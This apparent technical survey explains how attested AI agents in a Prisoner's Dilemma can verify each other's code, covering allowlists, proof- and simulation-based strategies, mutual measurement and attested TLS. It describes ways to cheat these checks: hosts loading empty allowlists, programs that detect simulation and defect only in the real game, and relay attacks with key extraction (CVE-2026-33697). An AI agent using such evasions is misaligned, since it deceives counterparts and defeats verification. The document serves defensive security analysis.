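The lists in this example have to stay outside the measured code, since otherwise every edit would change the agent's own measurement. But the host can then load an empty list, making the agent defect against everyone without changing its measurement. Putting the list's hash in the quote lets other parties detect this. Alternatively, the measured code can accept only lists signed by a particular maintainer.

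The maintainer of a shared list can exclude a competitor's agent or add a program that defects against the others. If each owner keeps a separate list, no single maintainer has this power, but every owner has to review the same programs. The work also grows quickly, because reviewers have to check how each pair of programs behaves together. Ten programs make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. A shared decision rule that reviewers can check once would reduce this work.

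Separate lists can also divide agents into groups that never cooperate with each other. Suppose two groups of developers list only their own programs. Under the simple allowlist rule, deciding whether to list the other group is the Prisoner's Dilemma again. If both groups list each other, they get 3 each. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 5, so neither group gains by going first.

The rule that checks both lists removes this risk. A group that adds the other's programs still gets 1 until the other group does the same, and then both get 3. Each group can therefore update its list when ready, provided it has checked that the other group's programs follow the rule.

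### Trusting a developer's signature

A signer rule accepts programs from a particular developer, so nobody has to list each version. When an SGX enclave starts, the processor verifies the developer's signature and stores a hash of the developer's public key in a register called MRSIGNER. Selvaraj, answering a question on Intel's forum, explains that attestation reports and quotes include this value alongside MRENCLAVE. The developer also assigns a product number and a security version number, which allow a more careful rule:

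```
if quote is valid
   and quote.signer == trusted_developer
   and quote.product == expected_product
   and quote.security_version >= minimum:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Releases that add features can share a security version if they are equally secure. In the example, 1.0 and 1.1 might both have security version 1, and the patched 1.2 might have security version 2. If every agent sets its minimum to 1, all three versions cooperate and the patch causes no disruption.

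If the minimums differ, the problem returns with the advantage reversed. If 1.1 requires at least 1 and 1.2 requires at least 2, then 1.1 cooperates while 1.2, the patched agent, defects and gets 5. This encourages owners to update but penalises those who haven't.

Companies already use signer checks to control access to secrets. Anjuna's *Identifying the software in Intel® SGX* describes a secret-management system that can check MRSIGNER before giving an enclave a secret. This is reasonable when the company that owns the secret also signs the program. Between competitors, a signer check lets the developer change the program's move without the other agent noticing. The developer can sign a version that defects, give it the right product and version numbers, and run it or sell it to a favoured customer, and its quote will still satisfy the other agent's rule. A thief with the signing key can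 do the same.

Developers need to protect their signing keys. For release versions, Intel describes a two-step signing process that uses a key stored in a secure facility. For test versions on Linux, developers can use a sample private key that comes with Intel's example programs. An agent should never accept a program signed with that sample key, because anyone can obtain it.

Intel has also kept its own list of approved signers. According to its instructions, a developer applies by submitting signature data, usually from an empty or dummy enclave. Intel can therefore approve a signer without seeing the program that the developer will release.

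### Proofs of cooperation

An agent that can read the other program's code doesn't have to rely on the developer's reputation. It can look for a proof that the program will cooperate, as DUPOC, also called DupocBot, does. The attested version first checks that the code it is reading matches the quote:

```
if quote is valid
   and measurement(build(their_code)) == quote.measurement
   and some proof of at most k characters shows that
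       their_code cooperates with my_code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

It is surprising that two copies of DupocBot cooperate when k is large enough, since each cooperates only after proving that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, around 95% guessed that the searches would fail and both programs would defect. Let p be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". The argument for cooperation goes like this:

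1. If p has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes p true.
2. This follows from DupocBot's code, so the proof system can prove step 1 itself.
3. A version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, applies to statements of this kind. If the system can prove that a short proof of p would make p true, then a short proof of p exists for every sufficiently large k.
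4. Both copies find such a proof and cooperate.

The proof of the theorem avoids an endless chain of "I know that you know" by constructing a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate". Oesterheld and Filan also note that the two programs don't need the same limit on proof length.

CupodBot reverses the default. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect:

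```
if some proof of at most k characters shows that
   their_code defects against my_code:
    defect
else:
    cooperate
```

CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it, but two copies with a large enough k defect against each other, by the same argument with cooperation and defection swapped. With k = 10, CupodBot cooperates even with a program that always defects, because ten characters are too few to prove that the program defects.

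Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot and that CupodBot would cooperate. They couldn't prove it by treating the programs as mirror images, because exchanging the moves in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved the result for a proof system that treats the two moves symmetrically:

1. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
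2. The same exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so their searches either both succeed or both fail.
3. DupocBot cooperates if its search succeeds, while CupodBot defects if its search succeeds, so they always make opposite moves.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, because the proof system proves only true statements. DupocBot must therefore be the one that defects.

This holds for every k, provided both programs use the same k. With the payoffs used here, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of their full formalisation, which is about 159,000 lines long.

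Another reason for attested agents to prefer DupocBot's default is that a host can withhold its agent's code. Without the code, DupocBot cannot prove that the other agent will cooperate, so it defects, whereas an agent with CupodBot's default would cooperate.

Proofs have not settled every pairing, even among short programs. Duclaux and colleagues determined the result for 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, including each program paired with itself. The other nine depend on the same unsolved problem about proof length as the thresholds in their transparency experiments. One of the nine involves a program that cooperates with DupocBot only because its own search for a proof fails. DupocBot may need more than k characters to prove that a search with limit k will fail.

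The time needed to search through every possible proof also grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that two DupocBots could finish in a fraction of a second if they tried a known proof first. An agent could send a proof along with its code, so that the recipient only has to check it. Finding any proof about a large neural network is harder, and Cooper and colleagues say it may be impossible.

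### Simulating the other program

An agent can also run the other program and copy its move. This works even if nobody understands the code, but two agents that do this will simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves the problem by having the program sometimes cooperate without running a simulation. After checking the code against the quote, an attested agent would do this:

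```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run their_code with my_code as its input
    make the same move
```

When two copies meet, each starts a chain of simulations that continues until a copy cooperates immediately. Every copy earlier in the chain then cooperates too. The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or nine if ε is 0.1. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

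The value of ε can't be too large, because a program that always defects still receives cooperation with probability ε. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a limit of two thirds for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The limit is lower for the payoffs used here. If Column's program cooperates with probability q, Row cooperates with probability r = ε + (1 − ε)q, and Column averages

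1 + 4r − q − rq

For ε up to one third, this is highest when q = 1, so Column does best by always cooperating. Above one third, Column can gain by defecting occasionally.

A simulated program must not be able to tell that it is in a simulation. Enclaves make this harder in a way the theory leaves out, because a program in a real enclave can request a report from the processor. A program that gets no report can infer that it is being simulated and cooperate, then defect in the real game. The agent should therefore cooperate only with programs whose decisions depend solely on inputs that the simulation can reproduce.

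Oesterheld's original program also doesn't extend easily to three players. Each simulation can start two more, so with ε at 0.1 the process ends at most 11% of the time. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw a random round number and then simulate all the programs in earlier rounds. If the program stores results instead of repeating simulations, the average running time stays manageable.

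Simulation-based programs that share a sequence of random numbers can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax value, including payoffs that require coordinated random choices. These are nearly all the payoffs a folk theorem could cover.

Without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem covers. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If the other two both hire lawyers against the defector, everybody gets 9, but one lawyer alone makes no difference.

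In Tennenholtz's theorem, the threat of two lawyers is enough to sustain cooperation. When programs simulate each other with independent random numbers, however, each program is in a different round and detects only defections from earlier rounds. A pirate can choose to defect only in late rounds, when the other two are unlikely both to detect it. Shared random numbers put all three programs in the same round, so the other two detect the defection together. To get this advantage, attested agents need random numbers that no host can choose.

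### When the two agents use different rules

Proof-based and simulation-based agents can cooperate with each other even if their developers have never communicated. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves this for DupocBot and the ε-grounded program, leaving aside limits on proof length. It also covers two other proof-based programs. One of them, PrudentBot, also requires proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ. The ε-grounded program does so with probability 1 − ε, so PrudentBot cooperates with it only if θ ≤ 1 − ε. The exact-match program cooperates with none of these four programs.

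An allowlist can work alongside these rules. If an agent's list includes DupocBot's measurement, DupocBot can use the agent's code and attested list to prove that the agent will cooperate. Only DupocBot then has to analyse code during the meeting. Reviewers can also prove or test in advance how two programs behave together, then add each program's measurement to the other's list. When those programs meet, they only need to compare hashes. Agents can keep the slower proofs and simulations for programs that nobody has reviewed.

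## How can two programs each know the other's measurement?

If an agent's allowlist is part of its measured code, changing the list changes the agent's measurement. Building the programs this way is easy when only one of them has to recognise the other. When each has to recognise the other, each measurement depends on the other, so the obvious method of writing each program's measurement into the other's allowlist never finishes.

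### The circular dependency

Suppose Row's developer writes program A and Column's developer writes program B. With invented, shortened measurements, the attempt goes like this:

1. Row's developer builds A and gets the measurement 4f1c.
2. Column's developer puts 4f1c into B's code, builds B and gets 92ae.
3. Row's developer puts 92ae into A's code, which changes A's measurement to d037.
4. B now contains an outdated value for A. Correcting it changes B's measurement, so A's copy is wrong again.

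Apache Teaclave's *Mutual Attestation*, documentation for a platform of several SGX enclaves, describes the same deadlock, in which nobody can decide which enclave to build first.

Write H for the measurement function and A[b] for program A with the value b inserted. The developers need two values that satisfy

a = H(A[b]) and b = H(B[a])

Substituting one equation into the other gives a = H(A[H(B[a])]). A solution might exist, but with a good hash function there is no better way to find it than guessing. With a 256-bit hash, each guess has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right.

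Adding more programs doesn't help if the references still form a loop. Without a loop, developers can build the programs in order, starting with one that refers to no others.

### One image for both roles

CliqueBot avoids the problem because it needs only its own measurement, which it can get from the hardware after starting. On AWS Nitro, for example, an enclave can request a signed document that includes its own measurements.

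Two programs with different jobs can use the same method if their developers combine them into one image. Each host starts the image with a setting that selects a role, such as buyer or seller, and the enclave includes its role in the data attached to its quote. Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, points out that besides checking the measurement and the stated role, the other side must know from the code that the program can't change its role later, acts according to it and reports it truthfully.

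The drawback is that every enclave carries the code for every role, and changing any role changes everyone's measurement. Zheng and Arden (2020), in *Secure Distributed Applications the DECENT Way*, object that this doesn't scale to applications with many components, especially since SGX enclaves at the time had only about 90 MB of usable memory. Two competing companies may be less concerned about size than about having to put both agents' decision rules in a file that both companies hold.

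### MAGE: exchanging unfinished hashes

*MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) describes how different programs can derive each other's measurements without a trusted third party. The method relies on how SGX calculates a measurement with SHA-256, a hash function that reads its input in blocks and updates a short internal state after each one. Anyone who knows the state after the first part of a file can finish the hash without seeing that part.

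MAGE therefore splits each enclave in two:

| Enclave | Loaded first | Loaded last |
|---|---|---|
| A | A's own code and data | Table containing s(A) and s(B) |
| B | B's own code and data | Table containing s(A) and s(B) |

Here s(A) is the state of the hash after the processor has read A's own code and data, but before it reads the table. The procedure has five steps:

1. Each developer reserves a segment of the same size, which the loader will add to the enclave last.
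2. A signing tool calculates the unfinished hash of everything before that segment. It also records how many bytes the hash has covered and where the segment will go.
3. The developers exchange these entries and arrange them in the same order, so that both enclaves contain an identical table.
4. When A needs B's measurement, it takes s(B) from its table and continues the hash from there, using its own copy of the table as the remaining input.
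5. The finished hash is B's measurement, and A compares it with the one in B's quote.

There is no circularity because s(A) depends only on A's code, and s(B) only on B's. If someone replaces B's entry in A's table with an entry for a program that defects, A's measurement changes and B no longer recognises A.

The method needs a measurement process that is deterministic, reads its input in sequence and can resume from an intermediate state. The shared table must also come at a known point in the sequence. Intel's standard loader doesn't put the table last, so Chen and Zhang modified it. They also describe a version for the standard loader, in which the enclave fetches whatever follows the table from untrusted storage and checks it against a stored hash.

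Deriving a measurement took 21.7 microseconds on a laptop, averaged over 10,000 runs. The total memory overhead was 62 KB per enclave, mostly for the code that finishes the hash. A 4 KB table has room for 85 enclaves, and a group of 10,000 would need a table of 472 KB.

In Chen and Zhang's workflow, the developers inspect one another's enclaves before they fill in the table. A can then recognise B, but it can't examine B's code for itself.

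*Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) develops a logic for reasoning about attested programs and uses it in a computer-checked proof about a small model of MAGE. In the model, enclave A signs the number 42, enclave B signs 43, and untrusted code carries the messages between them. The proof shows that any value B accepts as coming from A is 42, and any value A accepts as coming from B is 43, whatever the untrusted code does. The two guarantees depend on each other, and the proof handles this circularity with Löb induction, a relative of the theorem that lets two copies of DupocBot cooperate.

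Their model simplifies the hashing by assuming that hashing two joined pieces gives the same result as joining their separate hashes, which isn't true of SHA-256. It also covers only enclaves on the same machine, and it models a research processor design, not SGX. The proof supports the reasoning behind MAGE but doesn't verify Chen and Zhang's software or attestation over a network.

### Programs that can write out each other's source

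Imamura's solution gives each program the other's source code instead of an unfinished hash. It uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that self-recognising programs exist in Nakayama's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Let a and b be the two source codes, and let φₐ(x) be the result of running program a on input x. Each developer describes the behaviour they want as if both source codes were available as extra inputs. Call these descriptions f and g. The programs must then satisfy

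φₐ(x) = f(a, b, x)

φ_b(x) = g(a, b, x)

The unknown programs appear on both sides of these equations, as the unknown hashes did earlier, but the equations always have a solution if f and g are computable. Kleene proved this for one program in 1938, and a later version covers any finite number of programs. The proof also shows how to construct them.

The method works because a program can calculate a text that it doesn't store in full. The same trick lies behind a quine, a program that prints its own source code. In simplified form, program A looks like this:

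```
SELF = "A"
DATA = "...encoded bodies of A and B, plus the helper code..."

function source_of(name):
    return text that sets SELF to name
         + text that sets DATA to the value of DATA
         + the helper code
         + the body of the program called name

(A's body, which can call source_of("B"))
```

The line that copies `DATA` prevents an endless regress. The data block doesn't have to contain a copy of itself, because the function writes the block out from the value it already holds. B's file has the same data block and helper code, with B's name and body in place of A's, so either program can reproduce both files exactly.

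Imamura wrote tools that generate such programs in Python and in Nix, a language for describing software builds. In the Nix test, a 0.9 KB template for two programs produced two 3.4 KB files.

A can use B's source code to recognise B and to confirm that B checks A in return. It could also use the source for a DupocBot-style proof search or a simulation. But anyone who obtains one program's source also obtains the other's, so the method doesn't suit companies that want to keep their agents' strategies secret.

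### From source code to a measurement

If the hardware measures a script directly, A only has to reconstruct B's script and hash it. Most enclaves run compiled software, so A also has to build B exactly as B's developer did. Writing β for the build and μ for the hardware's measurement, A calculates

B's measurement = μ(β(b))

This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible, because compilers insert the time or a folder name, or because files get packed in a different order. Developers have to fix every variation in their own software and in everything it depends on. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Debian, a large Linux distribution, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of its packages that weren't reproducible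 fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 one.

Nix helps by pinning the exact version of every tool and library. In *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits describes using Nix to make SGX enclaves reproducible, so that outsiders can check a measurement against public source code. But Arko and Asad point out in *Kettle* (2026) that pinned tools can still behave unpredictably, so the compiler and build scripts must be deterministic too.

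Imamura tested the complete calculation on AWS Nitro, with two enclaves that each rebuilt the other's image and derived its measurement. A second version only hashed the other program's source, which shows how much of the time goes into the rebuild. Each figure is the average of ten runs:

| | Enclave 1 | Enclave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct and hash the other's source | 0.069 s | 0.064 s |
| Rebuild the other's image and derive its measurement | 6.853 s | 6.839 s |
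| Launch to result, hash only | 1.554 s | 1.429 s |
| Launch to result, with rebuild | 8.415 s | 8.524 s |

Seven seconds is a modest delay if an agent can do the work once, before it meets anyone. However, these enclaves only rebuilt each other. A realistic agent would have far more software to rebuild, and would need enough memory for all the build tools. The enclaves also ran in debug mode so that Imamura could time them from outside, and the hashing times are close to the limit of that method's resolution.

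The derived values matched those of the deployed images, but the enclaves didn't exchange and verify attestation documents. Imamura ran a full exchange between two Python scripts, using software imitations of a security chip. Each script measured itself, so a script could have been written to report any measurement.

### Moving the build out of the agent

An agent can avoid the rebuild if it has trustworthy evidence of what the build produced. Hugenroth and colleagues obtain this evidence by running the build in an enclave of its own:

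1. A publicly documented machine image starts inside a TEE.
2. It downloads the source code and records a hash of it before any of that code can run.
3. It runs the build in a sandbox, because build scripts can contain hostile code that might interfere with the record.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links the machine image, the source hash and the finished file.

This added 42 seconds at the start and about 14% to the build time, or up to 68% with stricter sandboxes. The build doesn't have to be deterministic, because nobody repeats it. The prototype built the Clang compiler without changes to its source code or build scripts.

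When two agents refer to each other, such a certificate lets A skip rebuilding B's program, but A must still reconstruct B's source by Kleene's method to know which source to expect. A can then accept a measurement from anyone, including B's host, if a valid certificate links that measurement to the hash of the reconstructed source. The certificate in *Attestable Audit* (2026) also includes a hash of the build settings, which an agent should check because the same source can produce different programs under different settings.

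Each agent now has to trust the builder's hardware as well. If the agents run on Nitro and the builder runs on an AMD chip, they depend on both Amazon and AMD. The agents also need the builder's measurement. Both can contain it without running into the original problem again, because the builder doesn't have to recognise the agents. Arko and Asad make their builder's image reproducible, so anyone can calculate its measurement from public source. They also stress that an attested build shows where a program came from, not that its source is safe.

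### What happens when one program changes

In the earlier example of a security patch, owners could avoid a breakdown by updating their allowlists before updating their programs. Agents built with MAGE or Kleene's method can't do that, because the information about other programs is inside the measured code. If A's developer fixes a bug, A's measurement changes, and B needs a new version too, even though B's own logic hasn't changed.

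Chen and Zhang consider this appropriate. A changed program may behave differently, so the others should inspect it again before they trust it. But this also means one company can't patch its agent unless every other company in the group cooperates, and a competitor might be slow to do so.

Imamura shows how to rebuild fewer programs after a change when not all of them refer to each other. Suppose A and B refer to each other, and both also refer to a program P that supplies prices. P refers to neither of them. Changing A then requires new versions of A and B but not P, while changing P requires new versions of all three. In general, a program needs rebuilding only if a chain of references leads from it to the program that changed. Imamura's current tools still regenerate the whole group after every change.

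### Supplying the values from outside

Agents that have to change often may do better if their programs receive each other's measurements after starting. This removes the circular dependency immediately, but leaves open who vouches for the measurements.

The simplest answer is for a trusted party to keep a list of measurements. Apache Teaclave puts the public keys of several auditors into each enclave's code, and the enclave accepts any list of measurements that the auditors have signed. According to Imamura, AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation* proposes an online notary that stores a measurement once a set number of authorised signers have approved it. After an update, the signers approve one new value and the other programs don't need to change. With any shared list, the agents depend on whoever maintains it.

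Another route uses a field that some processors let the host fill in at launch. The field appears in the enclave's quotes but doesn't affect its measurement. A's code can then contain B's measurement, while B's host puts A's measurement into B's field. When A checks B's quote, it also confirms that the field contains A's own measurement. Imamura describes a 2025 design by Momose and colleagues that does this on SGX, and notes that Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP have similar fields.

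In Zheng and Arden's platform, Decent, each host gives its enclave a list of accepted measurements. The enclave loads the list after the hardware has measured its code, and can't replace it later. A small helper enclave on the same machine then signs a certificate that contains the program's measurement, its public key and the complete list. Two enclaves communicate only if their lists are identical and include both of their measurements, so an enclave whose host supplies a different list can't communicate with the rest.

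The protocol requires identical lists, rather than having each program just check that the other is on its own list, because programs pass information on. Suppose A sends a secret to B, and B forwards it to a third program, C. If B's host could choose which program B accepts as C, it could pick one that leaks the secret, and A's check of B would still pass. With identical lists, B accepts only programs that are also on A's list. Zheng and Arden checked the protocol's secrecy and authenticity with ProVerif, an automated tool for analysing security protocols.

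The hosts on Decent need to agree on every entry in the list, and changing the list means restarting every enclave that uses it. The list can avoid those restarts by naming a verifier, an enclave that approves new programs under a fixed rule, such as requiring signatures from everyone whose data is at stake. Decent's design also has revokers, which withdraw approval from programs with known flaws, although the 2020 prototype didn't support them. An enclave that stops receiving messages from its revoker shuts itself down, since its host might be blocking a notice that a program is no longer safe.

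## How do two enclaves verify each other over a network?

Two agents verify each other by running the attestation exchange in both directions, over a network that either host may be able to read and alter. Each agent needs a quote from the other that matches the measurement it expects. It must also check that the quote comes from the enclave at the other end of its connection, because a genuine quote from another machine proves nothing about the program the agent is talking to.

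### Roles in attestation

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published a common vocabulary for attestation in RFC 9334. The architecture it describes, RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS), has five main roles. The last column shows who fills each role when Row checks Column.

| Role | Task | When Row checks Column |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself, such as a quote | Column's enclave |
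| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | Row's enclave, or a service it trusts |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | Row's enclave |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | Intel, AMD or Amazon |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Column's developer, or whoever maintains Row's allowlist |

Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, summarise the two message patterns in RATS. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier and waits for the result.

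When two agents meet, each is both an attester and a relying party, so the exchange runs twice with the roles swapped. The two directions can follow different patterns. In *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol that allows this. They note that an attester can reuse one passport for many connections until it expires, so a passport is weaker evidence of the enclave's present state. With a background check, an outside verifier learns who is contacting whom, and when.

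An agent can verify quotes itself instead of relying on an outside service. Miladinovic and colleagues work on Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on private data whose client checks quotes against a policy file. But the agent then needs verification software for every hardware family it might meet. *TrustMee* (2026) proposes that the attester supply this software along with its evidence, and provides components for AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. A dishonest attester could supply software that approves everything, so a competitor would need a reason to trust the software before relying on it.

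### A handshake in both directions

Most work on attested connections builds on Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures web connections. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys, usually through a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Row picks a secret number x and sends gˣ, and Column picks a secret number y and sends gʸ, where g is a public value. Row then computes (gʸ)ˣ and Column computes (gˣ)ʸ, so both get gˣʸ. The arithmetic takes place in a group where it is infeasible for an eavesdropper to recover x or y from the values sent.

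The exchange gives Row a secret shared with somebody, but anyone could have sent gʸ. The quotes have to establish that the somebody is an enclave running an acceptable program. In simplified form, a mutual handshake with attestation at the end goes like this:

1. Row's enclave sends a fresh random number and gˣ.
2. Column's enclave replies with its own random number and gʸ. Both enclaves compute gˣʸ and derive encryption keys from it.
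3. Column's enclave sends a certificate and signs the messages so far. Each side then confirms that it saw the same messages, which completes the TLS handshake.
4. Both enclaves derive a further secret value V from the finished session.
5. Over the encrypted connection, Row's enclave sends a nonce n₁ and Column's enclave sends a nonce n₂.
6. Each enclave requests a quote from its processor. Row's attached data is H("Row", V, n₂, Row's public key), and Column's is H("Column", V, n₁, Column's public key), where H is a hash function.
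7. The enclaves exchange quotes and public keys. Each checks the other's certificate chain, looks for revocations, and compares the measurement with its allowlist. It also recomputes the attached data from its own copy of V and the nonce that it sent.
8. If every check passes, the enclave sends an acceptance message.
9. After receiving the other side's acceptance, each enclave signs its move and sends it over the same connection.

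TLS already has a function for producing V, called an exporter. *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS* recommends putting the exported value into the quote so that the other side can tell the quote came from its peer and not from another machine. But the enclave's own code must compute V. If that code attests to any value its host supplies, the host can run the TLS session outside the enclave and still get a quote for it.

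The labels "Row" and "Column" matter when both agents run the same program. Without them, a cheat posing as Column could copy Row's nonce, wait for Row's quote, and send it back. Both the measurement and V would match. The cheat could then return Row's own signed "cooperate" as Column's move. *SEAT Architecture*, by Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, proposes separate values for each direction as a security requirement.

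Without step 8, Row's host could withhold Column's quote, so that Row's enclave would defect while Column's cooperated. Step 8 makes Column's enclave wait for an encrypted acceptance, which only Row's enclave can write. Row's host can still block the final move, so the order in which the agents reveal their moves remains a separate problem.

### Attesting before, during or after the TLS handshake

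The quote can also come earlier. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, compares three options:

| When the enclave produces the quote | Changes to TLS | Changes to certificate authorities | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | None | Yes | Replay and diversion |
| During the handshake | Yes | None | Relay and diversion |
| After the handshake | None | None | None |

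All three options also require changes to the software that uses the connection.

Intel's RA-TLS belongs to the first group and is one of the designs that *Insights from Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) maps out. The enclave generates a key pair, gets a quote containing a hash of the public key, and puts the quote into its TLS certificate. The client checks the quote, and the handshake proves that the server holds the matching private key. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* points out that this works only while the private key stays inside the TEE. A quote made before the client connects can't include the client's nonce, so it may describe a state that has since changed.

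Attestation during the handshake lets the client send a nonce first. Sheffer and colleagues prefer it because TLS handles everything, applications need no new code, and each side knows the other's state as soon as the connection opens. Miladinovic and colleagues note that attestation after the handshake leaves a short period in which the connection works but neither side has verified the other. To address this, an agent can wait to send its move until the checks are complete.

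Long connections need fresh quotes because a quote describes only one moment. Sardar argues that attestation during the handshake is therefore an unnecessary complication, since the agents need a way to attest afterwards anyway. But according to the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026, Jonathan Hoyland had found that exported authenticators, the TLS feature that Sardar's preferred design relies on, don't link successive attestations, so the first and second quotes could come from different devices. Sardar replied that measurements taken while the machine runs should solve this, but his model so far treated them as constants.

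### Relay and diversion attacks

In a relay attack, an attacker obtains a genuine quote from one machine and presents it as evidence about another. In a diversion attack, an attacker redirects a connection meant for one machine to a different one, and the client doesn't notice because the evidence contains no unique hardware identifier. An agent that cares only about the other program may not mind reaching another honest copy. But which copy it reaches matters if the agreement is with a particular company, or if one copy runs on a machine whose protection an attacker has broken.

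Sheffer and colleagues recommend combining attestation with ordinary certificates, which can identify the operator. Checking hardware identifiers is another option, but the verifier then needs a trustworthy list of them.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, examined seven ways of tying a quote to a connection during the handshake. They modelled each one in ProVerif, which assumes that the underlying cryptography works and searches for attacks on the protocol. This table lists what goes into the quote's attached data, and which systems used it according to the more recent Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*:

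| | Attached data | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random number in the client's first TLS message | None listed |
| 2 | Separate nonce for attestation | None listed |
| 3 | Early exported value, derived from the client's first message | None listed |
| 4 | Server's public key | None listed |
| 5 | Nonce and early exported value | None listed |
| 6 | Nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's AI (updated specification) |
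| 7 | Nonce, server's public key and early exported value | An early version of a proposed internet standard |

In March, the researchers had listed Meta's system under the first binding. They noted that Trail of Bits had reviewed it without using formal methods and hadn't found the relay attack.

The model requires that if a client accepts a quote in a session with secret s, and an enclave issued that quote in a session with secret t, then s = t. The researchers tested this for three secrets:

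- **Level 1:** the Diffie–Hellman secret gˣʸ
- **Level 2:** the key that encrypts the client's last handshake message
- **Level 3:** the key that encrypts the client's application data

They proved that level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1. All seven bindings fail even at level 1.

Bindings 1, 2, 3 and 5 use only values that the client supplied. A cheat can forward those values to a genuine enclave, collect a quote, and present it in a handshake that the cheat completes with its own key. Bindings 4, 6 and 7 prevent this by including the server's public key, so the cheat needs the matching private key as well. With the nonce and public key together, the attack has four steps:

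1. The client sends its nonce, and the cheat forwards it to a genuine enclave.
2. The enclave creates a key pair and gets a quote that covers the nonce and its public key.
3. The cheat extracts the private key from the enclave and uses it to complete the handshake with the client.
4. The client finds the right measurement, nonce and public key, and accepts the connection.

The assumption in step 3 is hard to meet. The flaw is listed in the public vulnerability database as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-33697* lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel hardware. According to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the rating assumes that the attacker has local access and that the attack is highly complex. In a game between agents, the potential cheat already has local access because it is the enclave's own host.

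The private key could also leak without a direct attack on the enclave's memory. Sardar and colleagues cite AMD Zen 5 processors, on which some forms of a random-number instruction could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. Software that relied on those values might generate predictable keys, though the researchers don't claim that this happened in any particular attested TLS system.

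Simple programming mistakes can be worse. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed two further flaws, each with a severity of 9.1. One let its software accept AMD evidence with empty or missing attached data, so a client could accept a quote that wasn't tied to any key or session.

The analysis covers only servers that attest to clients, and the researchers make no claims about other configurations. Two agents that attest to each other therefore can't assume that a security result for one direction holds when both attest. The absence of known attacks on attestation after the handshake also doesn't prove that it is safe. In the abstract of the talk *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar says his own proposal for this kind of attestation is still undergoing formal analysis.

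### Replies from vendors and protocol designers

Miladinovic and colleagues accepted the finding about Cocos AI, but argued that their protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE, since an attacker would have to break the enclave's isolation and intercept the connection. They still planned to fix the protocol because they didn't want its security to depend on a single assumption. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* describes version 0.9.0's new design, which sends evidence separately from the TLS handshake.

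Sardar and colleagues report that the Confidential Computing Consortium project archived its code in July 2026 and that in September Privasys, another vendor, moved to attestation after the handshake. They consider Contrast and Meta's AI still vulnerable.

At the March meeting, several participants questioned the assumption of a leaked key. Ionuț Mihalcea asked why the model covers only a leak of this key. Hoyland said that other, uncompromised keys can be used to prove that a compromised key is being used honestly. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems offered Diffie–Hellman as a counterexample to the idea that a leaked private key compromises everything. In TLS, somebody who steals a server's signing key can't decrypt its past sessions, because those depended on separate secrets. Sardar answered that keys can leak briefly, or through a fault in how the system supplies them.

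Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the fault lies in one type of protocol, not in the hardware. His company, Anjuna, sells an alternative in which a service verifies each enclave and then gives it a shared secret, which the enclaves use to set up their connection. This suits a company that owns all the enclaves, but two competitors would have to agree on who runs the service. A host that can extract a private key from its enclave could probably extract the shared secret as well.

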